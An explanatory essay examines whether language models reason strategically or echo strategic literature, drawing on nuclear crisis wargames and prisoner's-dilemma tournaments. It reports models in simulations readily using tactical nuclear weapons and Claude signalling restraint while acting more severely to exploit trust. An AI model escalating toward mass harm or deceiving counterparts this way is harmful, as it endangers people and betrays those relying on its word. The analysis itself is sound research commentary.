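# Whether language models understand strategy or imitate strategic writing

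## Strategy, and how a language model comes to write about it

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text by training on very large amounts of writing, and developers then tune them to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. In recent years researchers have given such models command of fictional states in crises and recorded what they wrote and did. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, set models from three companies against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On the fourth turn of a game in which each side feared a first strike, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that both governments might be "misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning". It called the result a "classic security dilemma spiral" and chose to de-escalate.

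That diagnosis would earn marks in an international relations exam, but the security dilemma has been in textbooks for decades, and the model almost certainly learned from them. The model may have worked out from the facts of the game that mutual fear was driving both sides to escalate, and acted on that conclusion, or it may have used the phrase because the scenario resembled texts in which it usually appears. The de-escalation doesn't settle the matter, because in the literature, too, this diagnosis tends to come just before advice to de-escalate.

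Some researchers regard such passages as strategic reasoning, and others as imitation of strategists' books. A third view is that "understanding" covers several abilities, and that a model can have some without the others and in different degrees.

### Language models in defence work

Armed forces already use these systems, mostly for paperwork. In late summer 2026 the US Department of War added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. According to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, over 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million staff had used the platform in its first nine months. The department intends to use its version of ChatGPT for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration.

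Other projects come closer to strategy. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2025) announced a wargaming lab in which commercial language models serve as advisers and adversary leaders in exercises for senior commanders. Its staff hope to run hundreds of games in days. The US Naval War College tried language models and other AI tools as analysts during Global 21, a wargame with over 700 participants. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk report in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* that the tools are improving but still have difficulty identifying which player decisions mattered.

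Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, imagine a staff officer at US European Command who gives a model data on recent Russian troop movements and asks for deterrent options. The question matters to that officer because advice the model derives from the situation should change when the situation does. If the model reproduces advice from the literature instead, the advice will be good only while the crisis resembles those in the literature, and it will read just as well when the resemblance ends. Likewise, if the simulated adversary's behaviour is a composite of Cold War writing, running the wargame a hundred times only produces more samples of that writing. As Payne notes, nobody proposes to let a language model make nuclear decisions, so the present concern is with advice and analysis.

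### How a model is made

Training starts with predicting the next word or word fragment in a stretch of text. The network assigns a probability to each candidate. Given "If we back down now, every rival will conclude that our threats are", it should assign a fairly high probability to "empty". The training procedure compares the prediction with the word that actually followed, then slightly adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections to make that word more likely. It repeats this over and over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes training runs that last weeks or months and use an immense number of examples from across the internet.

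Nobody writes rules about deterrence into the network. It retains whatever helped with prediction, which leaves it unclear what the network has learned. It could get better at predicting accounts of crises by storing many phrases along with the contexts in which they occur, or by tracking what each side wants, knows and can do, since that limits what can plausibly happen next. A large network could well do some of each.

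The model writes by picking one word at a time according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words, so a higher temperature makes its text more varied. The same model can therefore write different things and make different choices each time it is run on the same crisis, which is one reason not to draw strong conclusions from a single striking transcript.

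A network with only this first training (a base model) continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers train it further on examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score the model's outputs, and more training makes the model produce more outputs like the ones they scored highly. The raters can only score how an answer looks to them. For a crisis memo, that presumably favours prose that sounds measured and well informed, and perhaps restraint as well, whether or not the advice would have worked.

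More recently, developers have also trained models to reason at length, writing out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without this training answers "sugar cube" and justifies the answer line by line. A reasoning model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, then chooses the coffee bean.

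Part of this training rewards the model for correct final answers, which suits subjects like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check them. No computer can check whether a threat would have prevented an invasion. So outside formal games, any strategic skill a model gains from these rewards probably has to carry over from other subjects.

Developers disclose little about their training data, so the presence of any one book is usually an inference. The inference is fairly safe for the strategists' books *On Escalation* and *Arms and Influence*, because they are famous and published books do get into training corpora. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) studies how much of such published books can be recovered from models that anyone can download. The books it examines include *A Game of Thrones*, Mill's *On Liberty* and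 a diplomatic history, Margaret MacMillan's *Nixon in China*. Even if a model's training data included none of Thomas Schelling's own writing, it would include his arguments in syllabuses, reviews, military journals and encyclopedia entries. Payne thinks the models' strategic abilities probably come partly from this literature and partly from inclinations embedded in human language generally. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, suggest that nuclear strategists may now have a responsibility to write with future models in mind.

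### What the strategists argued

Strategic reasoning means choosing an action by considering what another party believes, wants and will do. The American economist Thomas Schelling supplied much of its modern vocabulary in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966).

Deterrence prevents an action by making its expected loss exceed its expected gain. For example, a state may station missiles within range of a neighbour so that the neighbour would expect to lose more by invading than the land is worth. Suppose the neighbour values the land at 10 and would lose 100 if the state fired the missiles. If the neighbour puts the probability of retaliation at p, its expected loss is 100p, so the threat deters it when 100p is greater than 10, or p is above one in ten.

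That probability is the threat's credibility, or how likely others think the party making the threat is to carry it out. A government that threatens to destroy a city over a seized fishing boat has made the 100 far larger but pushed p close to zero.

Schelling's most famous argument is that a party can raise p by giving up some of its own freedom, which is called commitment. For example, a general who burns the bridge behind his army can't retreat, and an enemy who sees the fire knows it. Signalling means conveying intentions or resolve through words or visible acts, such as sending warships towards disputed waters. Warships tend to persuade more than a press release because sending them costs money and risks a fight. Schelling also saw a use for seeming unreasonable, since other governments may believe a threat from a leader they think is reckless but dismiss the same threat from a cautious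 one. This idea is now associated with Richard Nixon's "madman theory".

In *On Escalation* (1965), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn arranged the possible moves in a crisis by severity on an escalation ladder of 44 rungs, from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. A state that calls up its reserves after a border skirmish has climbed a few rungs but still has more severe moves available. Strategists call an especially important gap between rungs a firebreak, and the most important is the one between conventional and nuclear weapons. A side has escalation dominance if it can force its opponent to retreat by credibly threatening to go to the next level.

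In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described how biases distort a government's reading of an adversary. A government might, for example, mistake a neighbour's routine military exercise for preparation to attack. Misperception is especially dangerous in a security dilemma, where the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. When one state builds air defences, its rival may conclude that its own missiles no longer deter and build more of them. The first state then sees its fears confirmed, even though both wanted only to be secure.

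In Jervis's account, the remedy for a spiral is close to the opposite of the remedy for aggression. Firmness stops an adversary who wants your territory but provokes one who is only afraid of you. The literature contains eloquent arguments for both remedies, and a model can produce either. To choose correctly between them, it needs to assess which kind of adversary it faces.

### Games with known answers

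A simulated crisis has no known correct answers, so researchers also test models on the small formal games that strategists and economists use. A game assigns each player a number, the payoff, for every possible outcome. A player's best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what that player believes the other player will do.

The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two states have signed an arms agreement, and each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep it (cooperate) or cheat (defect). In each cell below, the first state's payoff comes first.

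| | Second state cooperates | Second state defects |
|---|---|---|
| First state cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First state defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second state cooperates, the first gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The first state should therefore defect whatever it believes about the second. If it expects cooperation with probability q, defecting is worth 1 + 4q and cooperating is worth 3q, which is always less. So when the states play only once (the one-shot game), defecting is the best response to either choice. Two states that both see this get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

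Cooperation can be the better choice when the game is repeated. Suppose that after every round there is a probability w of another, and that the opponent cooperates until the first betrayal and then defects for good. Steady cooperation has an expected payoff of 3/(1 − w). Betrayal yields 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for an expected payoff of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation does at least as well whenever w is one half or more. But if both players know which round is the last, this argument for cooperating fails. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the final round, so cooperating in the round before cannot secure cooperation later, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A good player of the repeated game therefore has to consider how long the game is likely to last and what sort of opponent it faces. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language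 Models*, entered language models in tournaments of this kind.

These games have known answers, so they seem a cleaner test than a crisis, but they are also extremely familiar. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 in his computer tournaments around 1980, and many textbooks and web pages repeat them with the solution attached. A model that defects in the one-shot game may have compared 5 with 3 and 1 with 0, or it may have completed a familiar passage. Changing the numbers helps to separate the two. If the 5 is lowered to a 2, the best response to a cooperator becomes cooperation, even though the story about the arms agreement is unchanged.

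### Rationales and reasoning traces

Models also explain themselves, in two forms that are easily confused. A rationale is the set of reasons a model states for its choice, before or after making it, usually because the experimenter asked. Elbaum and Panter, for instance, instructed their model to write its "private thoughts" about strategy in under 250 words before committing to an action. A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model writes while it works towards an answer, like the comparison of pencil, coffee bean and candle. Reasoning models learn to write these traces in training and need no special request. Elbaum and Panter caution that their prompted reflection differs from the reasoning process in the newest models.

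Claude's sentence about the security dilemma is a rationale. On every turn, Payne required each model to write an assessment of the situation and then a forecast of the opponent's move before choosing its own, and the study quotes from those answers. The faithfulness of such text, of either form, is how far it reflects what produced the choice. Fluency is a poor guide to faithfulness, as with the model that answered "sugar cube" and gave a reason for every line of the riddle.

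## The case that models reason strategically

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, has probably made the fullest case that language models reason strategically. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a blog post about his nuclear tournament, he called strategy a "dance of minds" in which each leader has to judge how far to trust the other and what the other thinks of them. On this view, a model reasons strategically if it forms a view of its opponent, uses that view to choose its moves, and tries to influence what the opponent believes. Payne thinks GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash did all of this. He accepts that they learned from strategists' books, but thinks they use what they learned to work out what to do. In an earlier study, he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros of Oxford concluded that language models are a "new form of strategic actor".

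### The nuclear tournament

Payne had each model play six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. Over the 21 games and 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words. Every game set State Alpha, with 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, against State Beta, with 347 warheads and 140 divisions. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for rare minerals and a threat to the regime's survival.

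Each turn began with reflection, in which the model assessed the crisis, judged whether its opponent's words had matched its deeds, and rated its own skill at forecasting. It then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it publicly signaled what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. Each had a record of the opponent's signals and actions over the last five turns, and major betrayals stayed on the record for longer.

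The models chose from 30 options adapted from Kahn's ladder. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to their starting positions. The rest range from diplomatic protest to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option has a number: 3 for a formal protest, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a tactical nuclear strike (against a military target on the battlefield) and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. The models received only the verbal descriptions, not the numbers.

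Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level option, even just announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the simulation had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with an option one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline won. The win counts below leave out games that models played against themselves.

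| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins, open-ended | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins, with deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Average action, open-ended | 187 | 78 | 183 |
| Average action, with deadline | 198 | 200 | 180 |
| Average forecast error, in ladder points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Actions within 50 points of the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |

### What the deadlines changed

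With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won 75% of its games, up from 0% in open-ended play, while Claude went from 100% to 33%. Only GPT-5.2's behavior changed much. Claude's actions were about as severe on average as they were without a deadline, and it still won two of its three games against Gemini. Its win rate fell because it lost all three games to GPT-5.2, which it had beaten 3–0 in open-ended play.

The mineral race scenario suggests an explanation for GPT-5.2's behavior. The side holding more territory at the end of turn 15 would take all the deposits, and GPT-5.2 was behind when that turn began. It wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", weighed the danger of nuclear retaliation against "certain strategic defeat", ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. Its reasoning is much the same as the game theorists' argument about a known last round.

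With so few games, some of this could be luck. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been randomly distributed among its twelve games against rivals, all six would have been in deadline games about 3% of the time. How it played is stronger evidence than how often it won. Counting both sides of its game against itself, GPT-5.2 went to 450 or higher in one of six open-ended appearances and in all eight with a deadline, a split that chance alone would produce about 0.3% of the time.

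It is harder to say whether the deadline itself caused the change. The open-ended games used the alliance scenario and two scenarios about rising and declining powers. The deadline games used different scenarios, two of which included warnings of annihilation or the overthrow of the model's government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He mentions early games without enforced deadlines in which GPT-5.2 de-escalated even when told that survival required striking first. Those games are close to the right comparison, but he gives no tally of them.

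However, the open-ended games also had a last turn, and the models knew that play could not go beyond turn 40. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, one side slowly lost territory for all 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. A player reasoning back from the last turn would presumably have tried something on turn 40. Perhaps GPT-5.2 held back because nothing in that scenario made territory at turn 40 decisive, whereas the mineral race was explicitly winner-take-all. GPT-5.2 would then still be responding to incentives, but only to those the prompt stated outright.

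### Forecasts and signals

Claude misjudged GPT-5.2 on the last turn of that mineral race. GPT-5.2 had chosen major conventional operations for five turns running. Claude noted the pattern and forecast more of the same, writing that its opponent had "no incentive to de-escalate or change tactics". But GPT-5.2 was losing a winner-take-all contest with one move left, so it had about as strong an incentive to change tactics as a player can have. Claude had extrapolated from past moves. Gemini made a similar mistake in another game. It wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might conceal a real strategic strike, but forecast only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, one step below all-out nuclear war, and an accident turned the warning into war.

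Payne compares these failures to those of human leaders, who also notice dangers and then discount them. He puts more weight on the forecasts' overall accuracy. Claude's were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. But 50 points is a generous margin at the lower end of this ladder. "Limited military probing" has the value 50, so every option from returning to the start line (0) to all-out conventional war (100) lies within 50 points of it. A model that forecast limited probing on every turn would have been right whenever its opponent stayed conventional and made no concessions. Payne doesn't compare the forecasts with a constant guess like that one or with a rule that repeats the opponent's last move. Without such a comparison, the accuracy figures can't show that the models predicted their opponents' moves any better than a simple rule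 would.

The same margin affects what Payne considers Claude's most cunning behaviour. When Claude acted below 200 on the ladder, its action matched its signal 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500, they matched only 27% of the time, and in 70% of cases Claude did something more severe than it had signalled. Above 500, it did so 60% of the time. Payne sees this as a plan Schelling would have approved of, in which Claude earns trust while little is at stake and then exploits it.

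Some of this pattern comes from the measure. An action counts as a match if it falls within 50 points of the signal, so Claude could announce limited sanctions (20), order artillery and air strikes (60) and still be counted as honest. Higher on the scale, neighbouring options are mostly 100 points or more apart, so going one option beyond the signal usually counts as a deception. Grouping turns by the severity of the action also contributes, since turns on which Claude went beyond its signal are bound to collect in the upper groups.

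According to the detailed description of a turn, neither side saw the other's signal until both had acted. A signal therefore couldn't mislead the opponent about the action it came with. It could only build a reputation for later turns, and the opponent's record showed mismatches between signals and actions as plainly as matches. Claude does seem to have thought about its reputation, though. Before one nuclear escalation, in a passage Payne quotes, it wrote that its rivals "likely expect continued restraint based on my previous responses". This is a claim about what the other side believes and why, and Claude's next move made sense given that claim.

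### Nuclear use and the scoring rule

Payne counted tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic attack in 76%. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), he said the models are "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold". In King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), he described GPT-5.2 as a partial exception because it tended to limit its strikes to military targets and avoid cities.

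The 95% figure counts every game in which either side reached 450 or more. Two of the options above that line, at 850 and 950, are worded as threats, so a few of these games may have involved no detonation. The figure also includes games that crossed the line by accident. A critical forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only push a game upwards. They happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games, and produced two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear wars. In those two cases GPT-5.2 had chosen options at 725 and 950, and the simulation raised both to 1,000. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once. The post also gives figures by action, which are much lower, with no model choosing tactical nuclear use or anything above it more than 11% of the time.

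In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, however badly it was losing, so accident doesn't explain their absence. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to the start line, which made up 6.9% of all actions.

Whether this was good play depends on how the simulation kept score. After each turn, the side whose action had the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright. In Claude's game against itself, one copy was 3.95 points behind on turn 5. On turn 7 it threatened the enemy's cities (850) while the other copy made a lesser nuclear threat (350), and the gap of 500 helped it win outright.

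A state that cared only about territory would therefore want to choose a higher level of escalation than its opponent on every turn, whatever its opponent did, much as a player of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma does better by defecting. Escalation had drawbacks, since fighting wore down both sides' forces and the game ended in mutual destruction if both chose 1,000 on the same turn. But a concession immediately lost ground to any opponent who didn't concede as much. Another rule made a first nuclear strike even more attractive, because threats of strategic attack scored only 350 until one side had used a nuclear weapon.

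The appendices suggest that the models were given little of this information. Payne deliberately hid the ladder's numbers so that the models couldn't simply optimise them, and the scenario texts he prints contain nothing about the higher action gaining territory. The mineral race comes closest, since its text makes territory decide the winner, but it doesn't explain how to gain any. On each turn the models received the military balance and the opponent's recent moves. They evidently received the territory balance too, because they quote it to two decimal places. So a model could have inferred the rule from the results of each turn.

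If the models worked out that the scoring rewarded escalation, Claude's steady escalation was skilful, and GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games was a failure to learn. But the models may have escalated for some other reason, perhaps because the scenario texts were alarming, and the scoring happened to reward them for it. The win rates would look the same in both cases. Checking whether the models escalated more after turns on which the higher action had gained ground could help distinguish the two explanations, but Payne reports no such analysis.

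It also isn't clear that the models were trying to win by this measure. Payne assumes that a rational state would pursue its security, with territory as a rough stand-in, and he acknowledges that the code doesn't make this goal explicit. In one of the games it lost, GPT-5.2 gave its objective as recovering territory "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment". A real government with that aim might be fairly content to lose some territory over 40 turns if it avoided nuclear war.

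The scoring also limits what the tournament can show about deterrence and surrender. Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred, because opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. But in this game, backing down lost territory immediately and gained little beyond a lower risk of mutual destruction. He suspects that concessions were missing either because training makes capitulation hard for models or because models regard any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A player who understood the scoring would also have refused to concede, and so would a player who simply believed the briefing, since the alliance scenario warns that weakness will set off a cascade of defections.

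### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

Payne's earlier study with Alloui-Cros, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, avoids several of these problems because the models knew the rules and the goal. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Six of them began with 24 players, two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten hand-written strategies. These strategies included Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, and one that plays at random. Every player met every other, and over five phases the strategies that scored well gained copies while those that scored poorly died out. The seventh tournament put models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the same pool.

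Before each move, a model received the payoffs, the match history, the probability that the match would end after each round, and an instruction to maximise its total score. It wasn't told what kind of player it faced. The models made 31,949 decisions and gave a short rationale for each.

The probability of ending was 10%, 25% or 75%, and it changes what a good player should do. With these payoffs, steady cooperation against an opponent who never forgives a betrayal is the better choice only while the chance of ending is below 50%. Against such an opponent, then, a good player should cooperate at 10% and 25% and defect at 75%. These are the cooperation rates of the newer pair of models:

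| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini switched from cooperating to defecting in the range where the arithmetic favors defection. GPT-4o mini cooperated more as the expected length of a match fell. It died out by the third phase of the 75% tournament, while Gemini grew from two copies to sixteen.

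### Could the models have remembered how to play?

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory can't explain these results, because the literature contains no matches against rival language models, and because random players and uncertain endings create far too many situations for a model to have memorised.

This does rule out the recall of whole games, but a sceptic can still argue that the models remembered a general rule. Axelrod's tournaments showed that a simple rule can do well against unfamiliar opponents. A rival language model isn't very novel to the player either, because it appears in the prompt as a string of Cs and Ds, as a hand-written program would. However, Gemini wasn't just playing Tit for Tat, which returns to cooperation after defecting against a player who had cooperated. In the 10% tournament, Gemini returned to cooperation in that situation only 20% of the time. It was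 either following some less famous rule or reasoning about its moves.

They also cite the models' distinct styles as evidence. Gemini and the OpenAI models presumably learned from the same literature, yet they play differently. In the tournament with all three companies, Claude 3 Haiku went back to cooperating 63% of the time after an opponent had exploited it, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. Payne makes the same point about the nuclear games. In the alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 playing itself never went above 125, while Claude and Gemini escalated to 850 within 16 turns.

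But companies tune their models differently, and tuning could produce a style with no reasoning behind it. Payne himself suspects that tuning by human feedback made GPT-5.2 restrained, though he says nobody outside OpenAI could prove it. GPT-4o mini's strong tendency to cooperate was as distinctive as any style in the 2025 study, yet Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest it could be described as "naïve or non-strategic". The styles aren't especially stable, either. Payne finds "striking parallels" between his two studies, but Claude was the most forgiving player in 2025 and the "calculating hawk" of 2026. The studies tested different versions of Claude, so these results don't contradict each other, but they give little support to the idea of a lasting strategic character.

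Gemini's response to the expected length of play is better evidence, since a fixed style can't explain a swing from 77% cooperation to 2%. GPT-5.2 also showed less restraint when it faced a deadline. But the ability seems inconsistent. Google's model adjusted in the prisoner's dilemma and OpenAI's didn't, while in the nuclear games OpenAI's model adjusted and the average severity of Gemini's actions hardly changed. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each condition of the prisoner's dilemma only once. And Gemini may have been repeating the textbook lesson to defect when the game is nearly over, since the prompt stated the probability of ending and the payoffs were the famous ones. To show that Gemini calculated its answer, an experimenter would have to change the payoffs so that the textbook lesson was wrong.

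### Cold War cues

A more specific version of the memory objection is that the nuclear tournament primed the models to re-enact the Cold War. Payne modelled the two states on the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1958 to 1962. President Alpha is young, charismatic and Harvard-educated, and has had early foreign-policy setbacks. Premier Beta rose from humble origins and combines "peasant wisdom" with ideological fervour. Readers familiar with the Cuban missile crisis will recognise Kennedy and Khrushchev.

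Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its style in either role, and that different models played very differently when given the same briefing. He argues that if Cold War cues had determined their play, the models should have converged on careful crisis management that stopped short of nuclear use, but they did not.

Having each model play both roles helps address the suspicion that it behaved differently as "America" than as "Russia", but it can't exclude a Cold War influence on both roles. More seriously, the argument about convergence confuses what happened in the Cold War with what people wrote about it. The real crises ended without nuclear use, but the strategists' books discuss limited nuclear strikes at length. Payne recognises this elsewhere in the study when he suggests that the models' readiness to use tactical weapons may come from Cold War literature that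 treats such weapons as usable. That literature also includes hawks, doves and madmen, so three models could all imitate it and still play differently.

Payne's point about Kahn has the same problem. The prompts mentioned "escalation control" and an "action rung", but gave no instructions about thresholds or firebreaks. The models discussed these anyway, and Payne infers that they "extracted Kahn-style strategic logic from the situation at hand". They could just as easily have learned that logic in training.

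Payne also defends the historical setting, arguing that it lets models draw on knowledge they would use in practice. He says a crisis with no historical resonance would test a "different (and arguably less policy-relevant) question". But such a crisis would be the test most likely to produce different results from a model that reasons and a model that imitates.

One game offers some evidence against simple priming. The first-strike scenario puts strong pressure on the player to launch. Its briefing reports "with high confidence" that the enemy is about to attack, and warns that whoever hesitates faces annihilation. Claude opened by returning its forces to the start line. It pointed out that another part of the briefing described its intelligence as only "moderate with significant gaps", and that acting on bad intelligence could start the war it was trying to prevent. Claude had used the less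 dramatic part of the briefing to question the rest, and it went on to win. In another game of the same scenario, Gemini launched strategic nuclear war on turn 4. Doubt about intelligence is a familiar theme in writing on nuclear false alarms, so Claude may have been imitating that writing, but the scenario's own cues favored launching.

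## The case that models echo strategic literature

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who study nuclear crises by having people play wargames, weren't surprised that Payne's models escalated. They argue that the models learned strategy from a one-sided literature. They list Schelling, Kahn, Bernard Brodie and Jervis among the canonical authors, who wrote mainly about threats, commitment and resolve. Surveys and wargames on nuclear decisions tend to start when someone is already considering nuclear use. Strategists have written far less about how to pull a fierce conventional war back from the nuclear threshold, how to end a nuclear war after a few detonations, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war.

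Government statements add another bias, because officials trying to make deterrence work overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. In private, officials and experts question how credible such threats are, but Panda and Reddie doubt that much of this discussion gets into a training corpus. A model trained on the public record would therefore have been exposed to much more resolve than hesitation.

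They call this "a plausible explanation" of the escalation and admit that nobody really knows how models weigh such material. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had raised the idea earlier, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), after they put language models in charge of eight fictional nations and saw less de-escalation than they would have expected from people. They suggested that the models were biased towards escalation because international relations scholars focus on it, and said that future experiments needed to test this.

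Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, who co-wrote that study, told Politico that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," an American general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons. "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," she said, adding that her team didn't really know why. Her remarks, reported by The Decoder, concerned GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2, all now several generations old.

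If models are better at escalation than de-escalation, that imbalance supports the sceptic more than the escalation itself does. Threats and reassurance depend on the same logic. Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* that a threat to shoot anyone who takes another step deters only if people also believe they will be safe if they stop. Someone who understood why threats succeed or fail would therefore already understand much of de-escalation. A model that had absorbed a lot of writing about threats but little about reassurance would be good at one and poor at the other, which is roughly what Schneider describes.

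### What a skewed library can explain

Still, the training text may be less skewed towards strategic literature than this account requires. It presumably also includes novels about nuclear war, survivors' testimony from Hiroshima and decades of campaigning for disarmament, and hardly any of that writing treats nuclear weapons as tools of bargaining. A sceptic can answer that a prompt written like a crisis briefing makes the model imitate crisis briefings. That is probably a narrower claim, though, because the escalation would then depend on how the experimenter wrote the prompt as well as on the balance of the training text.

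The strategists weren't so one-sided. Jervis, who is on Panda and Reddie's list, explained why firmness provokes a frightened adversary. The Decoder's example of a peaceful outcome that writers rarely cover in detail is the Cuban missile crisis, an odd choice because historians have studied few crises more closely. Payne puts the recorded deliberations of Kennedy's advisers at 43 hours and about 260,000 words, and historians have published transcripts full of private doubt. The point about missing material works better for crises that never began, because a government that quietly lets a provocation pass leaves very little to write about.

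If the skew is as strong as Panda and Reddie think, it would explain a model's inclinations, but a student who had learned strategy from the same texts would share them. She would turn to threats early and have little to say about how to lose gracefully. Her teachers might blame the reading list, but they wouldn't conclude that she had failed to understand deterrence. Panda and Reddie come close to saying this when they suggest that real leaders might also need better writing on how to tolerate defeat.

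A student who understood Schelling would know why governments exaggerate their resolve, so she would discount what they say about it. A model that could recite Schelling's theory but still took official statements at face value would not be applying the theory to its own sources, and that would be a real failure of understanding.

There is little evidence on this. Payne's models discounted some statements. One wrote that its opponent's "pattern of mismatched signals" suggested either deception or poor impulse control, but the prompt had supplied the record of those mismatches. Discounting a doctrine learned in training, without such a record, is harder, and none of these studies tested it.

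In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, more directly dispute the view that models escalate because of their training corpus. In a handful of runs, their models found ways out of a crisis until the experimenters gave one side an explicit goal. The training corpus was the same throughout, so it can't be the whole explanation.

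### France invades Russia

League and Dawson also provide the clearest example of echoing. In a set of Napoleonic wargames they ran with language models, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game.

The comparison with a student fails here, because historians treat that invasion as one of the great military blunders, and a student who had read about it would be more reluctant than most to repeat it. The models repeated it anyway. League and Dawson call their testing limited, and they don't give the number of runs or the prompts. If the prompt told a model to act as Napoleon, invading may have been a reasonable way to follow instructions. But a player paying attention to the game should sometimes have found a reason not to invade.

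One proposed test starts a model in an exact copy of a historical situation, then changes more and more of it to find out when the model stops following history. This is easier to do for 1812 than for a nuclear crisis, because Napoleon's invasion of Russia is easy to recognise, while a fictional nuclear power has no historical war to re-enact. If a model is reciting in a nuclear scenario, it will be repeating kinds of argument and typical sequences of moves, which are much harder to distinguish from reasoning.

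### Nothing to lose

Another sceptical argument would apply even if the library were perfectly balanced. Payne reported that his models showed "little sense of horror or revulsion" at all-out nuclear war, although he had reminded them of the consequences. Tong Zhao, a visiting scholar at Princeton, told New Scientist that the problem may go beyond missing emotion and that models "may not understand 'stakes' as humans perceive them", as quoted by Common Dreams.

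In one game Gemini threatened to launch against its enemy's cities and declared that "we either win together or perish together". A president who wrote that would be talking about his own death and his family's, but Gemini had nothing to lose, since the program would end in much the same way whoever won. Rivera and colleagues report that GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later tuning, noted that many countries have nuclear weapons and justified a strike with "We have it! Let's use it."

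Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control at the US National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the American system leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to a president in order to draw on the president's "own experiences, thoughts, feelings". He also said that people in power in every nuclear state he discussed have really not wanted to use the weapons. According to TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen worries that AI agents could amplify each other's responses, whereas people would be more measured.

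Payne has some sympathy with this view. In 2021 he argued that AI lacks the "embodied, emotional substrate" of human strategic judgement. In a statement that Live Science quoted, he said GPT-5.2's efforts to limit its strikes suggest "some internalised norm", though not the "visceral taboo" that has restrained people since 1945.

The argument from stakes confuses not caring about a loss with not knowing how large it is. In the earlier example of a neighbour tempted to invade, a model can work out what chance of retaliation should deter the neighbour, and can recognise that a capital city is worth far more than the disputed land, without dreading the loss. An analyst in London can likewise understand a distant border war without having a personal stake in it. A model's indifference is a strong reason not to let it make the decision, but weaker evidence that it doesn't understand what the decision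 involves.

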